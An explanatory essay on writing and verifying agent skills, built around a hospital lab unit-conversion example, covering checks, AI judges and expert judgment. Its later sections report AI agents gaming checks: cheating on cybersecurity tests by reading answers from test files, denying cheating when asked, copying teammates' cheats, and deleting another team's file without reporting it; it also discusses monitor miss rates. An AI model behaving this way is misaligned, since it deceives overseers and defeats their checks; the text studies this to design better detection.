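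### Fixed steps or stated aims, prose or script

A skill can prescribe exact steps, or it can state an aim and let the agent work out how to achieve it. Anthropic recommends choosing between these based on how fragile the task is. Its sample instructions for a database migration give one command and forbid any changes to it, while those for code review list what to look for and leave the rest to the agent. *Agent Skill best practices*, the guide for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, gives similar advice.

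The laboratory task needs both fixed steps and stated aims. A value conversion has one right answer, so its steps should be fixed. How to find evidence about a doubtful result depends on the patient's record, so it is better to state the aim.

Fixed arithmetic also belongs in a script. A capable model would usually convert glucose correctly, but it might occasionally apply the wrong factor in a long file. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives one mmol/L as 18 mg/dL for glucose but 11.312 mg/dL for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The factors and limits should be in a plain table that the script uses, because the biochemist would find code harder to read and correct. Repeating them in the instructions would create a second copy that might not match the table after an edit.

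For glucose, the script can calculate two readings, one with the unit on the label and one with the other unit. It accepts the label if the labelled reading is between 50 and 450 mg/dL, or if it is the only one of the two that a living patient could have. It corrects the label if the labelled reading is impossible and the other is between 50 and 450 mg/dL. It holds everything else for a person to review.

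| Result as received | Reading with its own label | Reading with the other unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 mg/dL | 97 mg/dL | 1,747 mg/dL | Accept |
| 2.5 mmol/L | 45 mg/dL | 2.5 mg/dL | Accept |
| 5.4 mg/dL | 5.4 mg/dL | 97 mg/dL | Correct |
| 44 mmol/L | 793 mg/dL | 44 mg/dL | Hold |
| 44 mg/dL | 44 mg/dL | 793 mg/dL | Hold |

Because of this caution, a biochemist will have to confirm results labelled 44 mg/dL (the last row), even though most are probably genuine. That seems acceptable, since a result this low needs someone's attention anyway.

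The table should give a reason for every limit. Anthropic warns against "voodoo constants", numbers in a script that nobody can explain. In the example, 50 and 450 are the hospitals' median limits for urgent notification. The example also treats readings below 10 or above 2,000 mg/dL as impossible, but these limits are illustrative, and the group's own clinicians would have to set the real ones. Bradwell and colleagues had clinicians review every conversion formula.

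Anthropic's general advice is that scripts should handle errors themselves, and its sample script creates an empty file if the one it needs is missing. This would be harmful in the laboratory script, because if a hospital's results failed to arrive, an empty file would make it look as if the hospital had done no tests that day. The script should stop and report the error instead.

### Reasons, exceptions and worked cases

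Agents sometimes skip a step even when the skill includes it. Anthropic describes Claude writing a regional sales query without filtering out test accounts, even though the skill included that rule. Anthropic suggests making the rule more prominent or using stronger wording, such as "MUST filter". Skill writers can also explain the reason for a rule. *Skill Authoring Best Practices*, a guide from the agent-workflow project BMad Method, argues that an agent that understands the purpose of its work improvises better than one that merely follows steps. This is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than experiments.

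Explanations take up space in the context window, so an author can't explain everything. Anthropic compares a 50-token instruction for extracting text from a PDF with a 150-token version that begins by explaining what a PDF is. The model already has that general knowledge, but not this hospital group's reason for keeping the original value beside the corrected one. Without the reason, that step looks unnecessary. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson record every change with the earlier values so that users can reverse it, and the skill should include that reason in a sentence.

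The author may also add steps that practitioners know they should take but often skip. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Design principles for skills*, by a technical writer, recommends writing down "what you should do" as well as what you actually do. For example, a sudden increase in a hospital's mislabelled results could mean that its computer system has changed, but the biochemist might never have had time to count them. Nobody has tried such a step in daily work, so the author should test it like any other guess.

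An exception that changes one step should go beside that step, where the agent will see it in time. Exceptions that affect the whole task can have their own heading.

A worked case is most useful near the boundary of a rule. The agent would learn little from an example with 97 mg/dL, but 5.4 mg/dL and 44 mmol/L together show that an odd-looking value alone doesn't justify a correction. With only the 5.4 mg/dL example, the agent might learn to correct anything unusual.

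### When to stop and whom to tell

"Ask a person if unsure" is a weak instruction, because an agent can be confident and wrong. The skill should name a condition the agent or script can recognise, the person to contact, what to send, what to do in the meantime and a deadline for escalating. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women*, a 2026 case report about a failed unit conversion, describes laboratory staff who recognised that a result might be wrong but escalated it only a week later.

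The agent can make the biochemist's decision easier by collecting evidence. Glucose affects the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, called osmolality. *Clinical features and outcomes of hyperglycemic hyperosmolar syndrome*, a study at a Japanese hospital, estimates it as

$$\text{osmolality} = 2 \times \text{sodium} + \frac{\text{glucose}}{18} + \frac{\text{urea}}{2.8}$$

with sodium in mmol/L and the other two in mg/dL. Glucose contributes about 44 to the total if the true value is 793 mg/dL, but only about 2 if it is 44 mg/dL. If the laboratory also measured osmolality directly, the gap should show which reading is more likely. Alcohol can raise osmolality too, and many patients will not have had the test, so the skill asks the agent to send this evidence but not to decide from it.

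### The finished text

```markdown
---
name: harmonising-lab-units
description: Converts numeric blood test results from several
  hospitals to common units and finds mislabelled units. Use when
  adding laboratory results to the same-day patient list, or when
  a unit on that list is missing or looks wrong. Not for research
  datasets, or for urine, spinal fluid and other samples.
---

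## What you need
Each result needs a test, value, unit, sample type, hospital,
collection time and record number. If the unit or sample type is
missing, treat the result as HOLD. Do not guess it from the value.

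## Steps
1. Run `python scripts/convert.py results.csv`. Do not convert
   values yourself, because the factor differs between tests. If
   the script reports an error, stop and tell the data team.
2. Follow the script's decision for each result:
   - ACCEPT: add the converted value to the list.
   - CORRECT: add the converted value, marked "unit corrected".
   - HOLD: follow "When to stop". Do not pick the likelier reading.
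3. Save the original value and unit with every change. Without
   them, nobody can undo a wrong correction.
4. Count the corrections for each hospital. If there are more than
   five in a day, tell its laboratory. Its system may have changed.

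## Exceptions
- A result far outside the normal range can be right. Many of these
  patients are seriously ill.
- Bedside meters may use a different unit from the hospital's main
  laboratory. Do not assume that a hospital uses only one.

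## Examples
Glucose 5.4 mg/dL: CORRECT. The label is almost certainly wrong,
and 5.4 mmol/L is an ordinary result. Add 97 mg/dL, marked "unit
corrected", and save the original.

A glucose result of 44 mmol/L gets a HOLD because it could be a correct reading (793 mg/dL), a mislabelled 44 mg/dL, or 4.4 mmol/L with the decimal point missing. The first two are emergencies that need opposite treatments.

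## When to stop
For each HOLD:
- Show the result on the list exactly as received, marked "unit
  unconfirmed". Never leave it out.
- Message the duty biochemist at the hospital that sent it at once.
  Do not wait until you have finished the file.
- Send the record number, the possible readings and anything that
  could help to tell them apart, such as the patient's other recent
  glucose results, sodium, urea and osmolality.
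- If nobody replies within 10 minutes, page the patient's doctor.
Only the biochemist or the doctor can confirm the unit.
```

The hospitals would have to set the limits of five corrections and ten minutes themselves. The biochemist should read the whole text and correct it. Anthropic also recommends giving the skill to a fresh agent and watching which files it opens and which instructions it misses. The agent that helped write the skill is a poor choice for this test, because it still has the conversation in its context window and may not need the text.

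### Simulation charts at Siemens

Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, made a similar division between code and prose. They worked with Siemens software that engineers use to search for better designs, such as a lighter car battery. The software's charts are hard to set up well, and the people who know how are often busy.

The researchers interviewed two experts separately for 60 to 90 minutes each. An expert on the software said that the first question is always whether the search has *converged*, meaning that its results have stopped changing much. If it hasn't, the study isn't finished. The researchers turned this rule into a Python function. A visualisation expert said that a chart of the search's progress should show at most two variables and always include the best design, with solid lines for variables that have converged and dashed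 lines for those that haven't. The researchers added this advice to the model's instructions after an earlier version produced flawed and uninformative charts.

Twelve evaluators rated the charts for five requests from 0 to 3. They ranged from a simulation expert with 20 years' experience to an economist with one year of Python. The agent averaged 2.60 and the baseline 0.85, which Ulan uulu and colleagues report as a gain of 206%:

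$$\frac{2.60 - 0.85}{0.85} \approx 2.06$$

The percentage makes the result sound more precise than it is. If the scale had run from 1 to 4, the same ratings would have given a gain of 95%. The 1.75-point difference is easier to interpret and is still large.

It is less clear what caused the improvement. The baseline was a language model that could search manuals and code examples. The full agent added the coded rules, the visual guidelines and a classifier that sorted requests all at once, so the study can't show how much each helped, or whether a page of ordinary advice about charts would have done nearly as well. In one case, the baseline put 14 variables on a single chart whose axis ran from about −10⁹⁹ to 2 × 10⁹⁸, leaving nothing legible. An instruction to plot fewer variables and ignore absurd values might have fixed much of this without an expert.

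The pattern of the scores suggests that specific rules help. The agent improved most on the two progress charts, where it could apply the rule about dashed lines directly. Its scores on those charts rose from 0.50 to 2.75 and from 0.42 to 3.00. On two charts of relationships between variables, its scores rose from 1.17 to 2.00 and from 1.42 to 2.50.

Ulan uulu and colleagues describe the results as expert-level, but the evaluators did not rate the experts' own charts on the same scale. In the paper's side-by-side examples, one of the agent's charts was less insightful than the expert's, and another did not pick out an unusual design that the expert's chart revealed. Still, the visualisation expert's rule was clearly worth writing down, because an engineer who made a progress chart by hand used solid lines for everything, and readers couldn't tell which variables had converged.

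### Common defects in published skills

Most published skills lack several of the parts described here. For *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), Hong, Imani and Ahmed collected one SKILL.md file from each of 238 popular software repositories. About half the files contained step-by-step instructions. Only 18% had a section of examples, and 11% had a section on handling ambiguous situations.

The researchers also gathered advice on writing skills from 29 online sources and turned it into a list of 26 defects, which they call "smells" after the programmers' term for signs of poor code. The average file had 10.5 smells, and only one file had none. The table lists the smells most relevant to the parts of a skill.

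| Part of the skill | Defect | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The description omits what the skill does, when to use it or useful keywords | 32% |
| When it applies | No rules about when or how to use the skill | 44% |
| Steps | No script for work that a script would do better | 66% |
| Steps | An exact series of commands that leaves no room to adapt | 62% |
| Reasons | Nothing to discourage the agent from skipping required steps | 94% |
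| Exceptions | Common problems and their solutions are missing | 71% |
| Worked case | No example | 34% |
| Stopping | Nothing to stop the agent from attempting an unsuitable or impossible task | 67% |
| Escalating | No way to ask a person | 77% |

These figures measure how often skill authors depart from common advice. Hong and colleagues did not test whether the defects make agents perform worse. Twenty of the 26 defects are omissions, so a short skill for a simple job can have many of them without being bad. Some of the advice also depends on the task. Anthropic's single command for a database migration could count as a defect because it leaves no room to adapt, even though that is intentional.

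The counts are also uncertain, because a language model looked for most of the defects and its results did not always match those of human readers. Two researchers read 53 of the files and found that 36% offered several tools without recommending one, while the model found this in only 8% of the full set. For skills with no way to ask a person, the two figures were much closer, at 72% and 77%.

That omission is probably the most serious for skills meant to carry an expert's know-how. An agent can't work out for itself which biochemist is on duty, or that this hospital group wants a person to decide about a glucose of 44.

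## Turning steps into checks

The laboratory skill requires the agent to save every original value beside the converted one. If the agent didn't save one, probably nobody would notice until someone needed to undo a correction. A check on that step would reveal the omission the same day.

### Five kinds of check

A firm check gives the same result on the same work every time, whoever runs it. The table lists kinds of checks from firmest to loosest. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, and a *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a piece of work.

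| Kind of check | Example from the laboratory skill | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the output | Code compares the results received with the results on the list | A few lines of code, and almost nothing to run | Any mistake the author didn't think to test for |
| Test on the trace | Code looks for the command that runs the conversion script | A complete log, and repairs when the tools change | A step that the agent took but did badly |
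| Required evidence | The agent attaches the biochemist's reply before it removes a "unit unconfirmed" mark | Extra work on every run, and someone has to read the evidence | Genuine evidence that doesn't support the decision |
| Rubric graded by an AI judge | A model grades whether a message gives the biochemist enough information | Practitioners' time to write and test the rubric, then a model's time on every run | Whatever the rubric leaves out, and the judge's own errors |
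| A person's sign-off | The duty biochemist confirms the unit | A practitioner's time on every case | Anything not visible in what the person sees, and lapses of attention |

Required evidence is in the middle because code can confirm that a reply exists, but only a reader can tell whether it settles the question. Evidence is strongest when it comes from a system that the agent can't write to, and much weaker when it is only the agent's own statement that it did something. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

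A loose check may still be the most important one. Only a person can sign off on a glucose result of 44. But it makes sense to run the quick, firm checks first, so that the biochemist doesn't spend time on a list with rows missing.

### Checks for three laboratory steps

No result should disappear between the hospitals' files and the finished list. Code can compare the number received with the numbers accepted, corrected and held:

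$$N_{\text{received}} = N_{\text{accepted}} + N_{\text{corrected}} + N_{\text{held}}$$

The totals can match even when a result is missing, if another appears twice, so the code should also match each result by record number, test and collection time. Even this check passes if a hospital's file never arrived, because its results were never in the input. Comparing each hospital's count with its usual daily number would reveal the missing file.

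The code should also check every conversion by converting the value on the list back to the original unit and comparing the result with the saved original. For example, 5.4 mmol/L becomes 97 mg/dL, which converts back to 97 × 0.05551 = 5.38 mmol/L. Rounding to a whole number of mg/dL can shift the value by at most 0.028 mmol/L, so a larger difference indicates an error. The check also fails if the agent didn't save the original.

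However, a wrong factor can cancel itself out. With the factor for creatinine, 5.4 would become 61 and then convert back to 5.4. The check should therefore include a few results that the biochemist has converted by hand. The check also can't show whether the original unit was right. If the agent relabels 44 mmol/L as 44 mg/dL, the number doesn't change and the check passes.

The last check covers escalation. For each result the script marks HOLD, code checks that the list shows the original value with the words "unit unconfirmed", and that the agent messaged the duty biochemist at the right hospital before finishing the file. If the message got no reply within ten minutes, code also checks that the agent paged the patient's doctor. These checks use the hospital's messaging log for the message and the page, because the list would look the same if the agent had contacted nobody. Code can't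 check whether the message made sense, so an AI judge could grade a sample.

This check misses cases where the script wrongly accepts an ambiguous value, because those cases produce no HOLD. The team can test for this error by putting an invented result of 44 mmol/L in a practice file and seeing whether a message goes out.

The author also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Holding back the whole list because of one missing row could delay a result a doctor urgently needs. Publishing the list with a visible warning and alerting the data team would probably be better.

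### Checking the result and checking the process

Suppose the agent guesses that 44 mmol/L should be 44 mg/dL, contacts nobody and happens to be right. A check on the result passes, but a check on the process fails. The supervisor learns from the result check that today's list is correct, at least on the points tested, and from the process check that the agent made a guess that could be wrong in tomorrow's list.

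Passing a process check gives some reason to trust lists that nobody has examined, but only if the procedure is sound. If the limits in the biochemist's table are wrong, an agent can follow every step and still produce a dangerous list.

Process checks matter most when the right answer becomes known late or never, or when skipping a step can itself do harm. If code can verify the whole result, process checks add little and may penalise an agent for finding a better method.

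*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) measured both results and process. It has 842 tasks, each built from a different published skill and set in its own isolated environment. In one task, the agent had to analyse the world's nickel supply using government statistics, industry pages and company reports. One criterion for the result was that the agent calculate each country's share of mined nickel. One criterion for the process was that it validate the main shares before reporting them.

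Eight models worked through the tasks in the same harness, and GPT-5.5 graded them. If $r_i$ is 1 when the agent meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the two scores for a task with $k$ criteria are

$$S_{\text{loose}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad S_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The loose score is the share of criteria met. The strict score is 1 only if the agent meets all of them. The table shows the averages for five of the models when they had the skill.

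| Model | Result, loose | Process, loose | Result, strict | Process, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 87.9% | 40.9% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 76.0% | 28.5% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.2% | 70.9% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 63.1% | 12.6% | 2.4% |

The weaker models came closer to the stronger ones in producing the required files than in following the procedure. Gemini 3.6 Flash met 86.6% of the criteria about producing a usable deliverable, against 89.2% for Opus 4.8. It met 71.1% of the criteria about testing the work along the way, against 87.3% for Opus. Li and colleagues conclude that weaker agents sacrifice procedure to get a deliverable finished. The weaker agents did skip more steps, but the reason can't be determined from the scores. The agents may instead lose track of their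 instructions during a long task.

Longer lists of criteria don't explain the low strict scores for process. On lists of exactly eight criteria, Haiku 4.5 met every result criterion 11.5% of the time and every process criterion 1.6% of the time. It is less clear how much each skipped step mattered, because the researchers found the criteria partly by comparing a run that used the skill with one that didn't. The process score therefore measures whether an agent followed the skill, not whether the skill's steps improved the work.

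Newer models would probably do better. Among the eight tested, loose process scores rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each month later a model was released, compared with 1.3 points for result scores.

### How small lapses add up

Part of the gap between loose and strict scores is arithmetic. If an agent follows each of ten steps 95% of the time, and lapses on different steps are independent, the chance that it follows all ten is

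$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So a supervisor who hears that the agent is "95% compliant" should expect something to be missing from about four runs in ten.

Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of the lapses and the agent then corrects them. Only 0.5% of steps would go wrong, and the agent would complete all ten correctly about 95% of the time, since $0.995^{10} \approx 0.95$. The same check at the end of the job might come too late for the agent to fix the lapse, particularly if the agent had failed to warn a doctor.

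Real lapses are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.8's loose score of 85.7%, with about eight criteria per task, would imply a strict score of about 29%. Its actual strict score was 40.9% because its failures tended to occur together on the same tasks. The calculation is therefore a rough guide, and a team should count complete runs directly once it has enough of them.

### Testing a rubric against experts

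A rubric-based check can fail because the criteria are wrong or because the judge misapplies them. In SkillForgeBench, a model drafted the criteria and two experts revised them by splitting compound criteria, removing trivial points about formatting and giving each criterion a clear condition for passing.

Two expert annotators then independently rated 1,611 criteria from 100 tasks on a scale of 1 to 5, considering factors such as relevance and whether a grader could observe what the criterion described. Their averages were around 4.5, and about 96% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. The averages are encouraging, but the agreement is not very informative because most ratings must have been 4 or 5 to produce averages that high. The annotators could easily be within a point of each other and still disagree about which criteria were weak.

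To test the judge, the researchers compared GPT-5.5's decisions with human judgments on 50 of the tasks that Opus 4.8 had attempted. GPT-5.5 and the humans disagreed on 3.6% of 941 decisions. Two runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed with each other almost as often, on 3.3%.

Raw agreement can mislead when most work passes, because two careless graders who tick nearly everything will also agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

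$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a criterion. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.90, so the judge did very well. That value implies chance agreement of about 64%.

Strict scores are more fragile, because a single changed decision can fail the whole task. If disagreements were independent, a human and the judge would differ on at least one criterion in about a quarter of lists with eight criteria. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a larger effect, lowering Opus 4.8's strict score on the same 50 tasks from 52% to 30% for results and from 26% to 8% for process. The three models graded by both judges stayed in the same order. Judges also disagreed in the mimeo experiments.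 A team can reasonably use one fixed judge to compare two versions of a skill, but a strict score of 30% doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of the work is fit to use.

None of these tests shows whether an expert would accept work that passes the rubric. To find out, a team can ask two practitioners to accept or reject, say, 50 finished pieces of work without seeing the rubric, then compare their decisions with the judge's scores. If the practitioners reject work that passed, their reasons may reveal a missing criterion. How often the two agree also matters, because a judge can't consistently match both if they often disagree.

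This takes up practitioners' time, and they may not enjoy it. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts helped write the criteria, and the team combined their grades with those of developers and an AI judge. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and, with limited knowledge of AI, struggled to design criteria. It may be better to show experts examples of good and bad work than to ask them for a rubric, and to have them grade only the cases where the AI judge is inconsistent.

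### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an AI judge reads every trace from the laboratory skill and raises an alarm when it thinks that the agent broke a rule. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. This sounds accurate, but if only 2% of runs contain a violation, most of its alarms are false:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

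Of 1,000 runs, 20 would contain a violation, and the judge would catch 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 clean runs, so 18 of its 67 flags would be correct.

The judge is still useful. A supervisor can read 67 traces instead of 1,000, and only two of the other 933 contain a violation. But after a few dozen false alarms, the supervisor may stop reading them properly. A second check with the same accuracy, run on the 67 flagged traces, would keep about 16 violations and two or three false alarms, so 87% of its alarms would be right. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, so adding a code test on the messaging log would probably help much more than running the same model twice.

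It is hard to know how many violations a judge misses. UK AISI, the security institute that tested the five models, revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had identified. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its review tool reported. That removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed.

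Long traces are especially hard to check. HackBench, a test that Meta released in October 2026, contains 169 traces of research agents that cheated, with the cheating inserted artificially in 128 of them. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the traces average 264 commands, and typically only one of these is the cheat. The judges had to identify that exact command. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which falls when a judge misses cheats or flags innocent commands. Finding the command is harder than deciding whether a run contains a cheat, but the result suggests that a 90% catch rate may be optimistic for long jobs. A judge that looks only for one named violation has an easier task.

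### What happened with surgical checklists

Hospitals have much more experience with such checks than companies that use agents do. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, that the team goes through before, during and after an operation. In the 2009 pilot study, at eight sites around the world, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after teams began using the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* compares these figures with those from Ontario, where hospitals across the province adopted checklists soon afterwards.

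*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Neither deaths nor complications improved significantly, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate before the checklist was 0.71%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. If it had fallen as steeply as in the pilot, there would have been roughly 360 fewer deaths in the second period. A study of this size could hardly have missed a drop that large, though it could have missed a small benefit.

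One explanation is that Ontario had less to gain, since its complication rate was already about a third of the pilot's. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent effects overall and apparently larger benefits in developing countries. Hospitals in richer countries may already have been doing much of what the checklist required, though such explanations are largely speculative, according to the review. If this explanation is right, the equivalent for an agent is a check on a step it never misses, which adds work without any benefit.

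Another explanation is how hospitals introduced the checklist. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid rollout, which had little organised support, with a sustained programme in South Carolina that reduced deaths by 22%. The checklist may also work partly by getting the team to talk, and requiring staff to fill it in doesn't guarantee a useful conversation.

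Some teams may not have done the checks at all. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the hospitals' reports of near-perfect use (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Evidence from elsewhere supports him. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but when trained observers recorded 854 cases at ten of them, teams often did not fully comply (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, which draws on observations of 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital, found that the hospital based its compliance reports on a separate form, not on the checklist itself.

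We can't tell from the Ontario data which explanation is right, and several may be. The separate form is the clearest warning for someone designing checks for an agent. A line where the agent writes "biochemist informed" is a compliance form of this kind. The messaging system's record of a sent message is much better evidence, because sending the message creates it.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

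Surgical teams may tick a box because they are busy, but an agent may look for the easiest way to satisfy a check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In the laboratory skill, an agent that had lost a row could copy another to make the totals match.

An agent can cheat even when a test checks its output against one exact answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent passes by submitting a secret string from the system it is attacking. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some had found published solutions online or read the answer from the files that ran the test. The submitted string was correct in every case, so detecting the cheating required an audit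 of the traces.

Kouremetis then added instructions not to cheat. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating. Instructions made four models cheat more, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A rule against cheating is worth including in a skill, but someone still has to check whether the agent cheated.

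Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

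The table shows the cheating rates of five models. The last two columns are calculations for the check described earlier, which catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of clean runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Alarms that would be right | Unflagged runs that would still contain cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 61% | 0.9% |
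| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 95% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% | 15% |

So a pass means different things for different models. With GPT-6.2 Astra, most alarms would waste the supervisor's time, but a run without one would almost certainly be honest. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about one unflagged run in seven would still involve cheating. A company would have to measure the cheating rate on its own tasks, which may offer more or fewer shortcuts than Gray Swan's. The published rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose average rate is 4.1%.

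Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's submission. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The team should therefore mark rejected work as a failure and also remove it from any record that other agents can read.

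These results point to a risk in running checks during the work. An agent needs to see a failed check to repair its mistake, but one inclined to cheat can use the same information to get past the check. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent most of the checks and hide a few, such as the match by record number and collection time.

Efroni builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks so that code can recognise when an agent takes one. The hospital group could do something similar in practice runs by leaving a file of expected row counts where the agent can edit it. No step in the skill requires changing that file, so an edit would be strong evidence that the agent was trying to pass the check without doing the work.

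## Handling the judgment that cannot be written

A senior scientist looks over an agent's analysis and says the result is "too clean". She is often right, but the only reason she can give is that real data doesn't look like that. A skill can't encode her heuristic as a rule because she can't name the cue, and because months may pass before anyone learns whether the result holds up.

Part of the heuristic can probably be written after all. If a paper reports ten experiments, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all ten succeed is only

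$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

so ten successes out of ten deserve a second look. Code can do this sum. It can also look for records that appear in both the training data and the test data, or for repeated measurements that agree more closely than the instrument allows. Asking the scientist about specific past results may turn up more cues, as it did with the neonatal nurses.

When an expert's judgment cannot be written down, a team can give the agent worked cases, train a model on experts' choices, or leave the decision to a person.

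| Option | When it suits | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked cases | The agent sees the same material as the expert, and experts agree | A few dozen past cases with verdicts | The agent copies an accidental feature of the cases |
| Training | The same kind of choice recurs thousands of times | A large record of choices, ratings or outcomes | The model learns whatever the record measures, which may not be good judgment |
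| A person | Errors are expensive, or the agent can't see the evidence | A reviewer's time on each case | The reviewer misses errors or adds new ones |

A team can combine them. An agent with worked cases can still send the doubtful results to the scientist.

### Choosing cases that mark a boundary

Good examples alone are not enough. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, asked leading models to design a graphic and gave them many examples of its house style. Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This may be because finished charts show what the designers like, but not how far a chart can depart from it before they send it back.

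Two cases show a boundary when they are nearly alike and the expert decides them differently. Take a laboratory that measures how living cells respond to rising doses of a drug:

- **Case A:** eight measurements from living cells lie almost exactly on a smooth curve. The scientist sends the result back.
- **Case B:** the curve is just as smooth, but the measurements come from a purified enzyme. She accepts it, because enzyme tests are often that tidy.
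- **Case C:** the measurements come from living cells again, and the points scatter a little more. She accepts it.

A and B differ only in the material, so the agent can infer that the material matters. A and C show roughly how much scatter she expects from cells.

To find such pairs, the team can start with old cases that the agent decided differently from the scientist when it had no examples. For each one, they look for the most similar case that got the opposite verdict. If the archive has none, they can change one detail of the original case and ask her to judge it again. A second expert then judges both cases without seeing her verdicts, and the team drops any pair on which the two experts disagree, unless later results have settled it.

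The team should also look for accidental patterns. If every rejected result came from the same software, the agent might learn to distrust the software. The team should leave some pairs out of the skill and use them to test whether the others have taught the agent anything. This test is needed because this way of choosing cases rests on reasoning, not experiments, and mimeo's trials did not settle whether a skill can transfer judgment at all.

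Comparing two cases sometimes lets an expert put the heuristic into words. If the scientist looks at A and B and says, "Cells are never that tidy," the team has a rule with a judged condition and should write it down. The team should keep the cases beside the rule, because the agent still has to know what "that tidy" looks like.

### Training a model on the community's choices

Worked cases have to fit in the context window. Training can use far more of them, but a trained model is harder to correct than a skill.

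Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to recognise promising research. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure that impact by citations. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having significantly more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper, earning a reward if it chose the more cited one. They call the trained model Scientific Judge.

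They showed it each test pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for a version built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
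| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

What the model learned therefore carried over to later papers, other fields and reviewers' opinions. It also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics. A preference for famous authors or fashionable subjects is unlikely to explain these gains.

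The researchers then used a smaller Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up studies. Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's for 81.5% of papers. The figure was 73.0% when the judge used in training hadn't itself been trained on citations, so much of the improvement apparently didn't depend on what the judge had learned from them.

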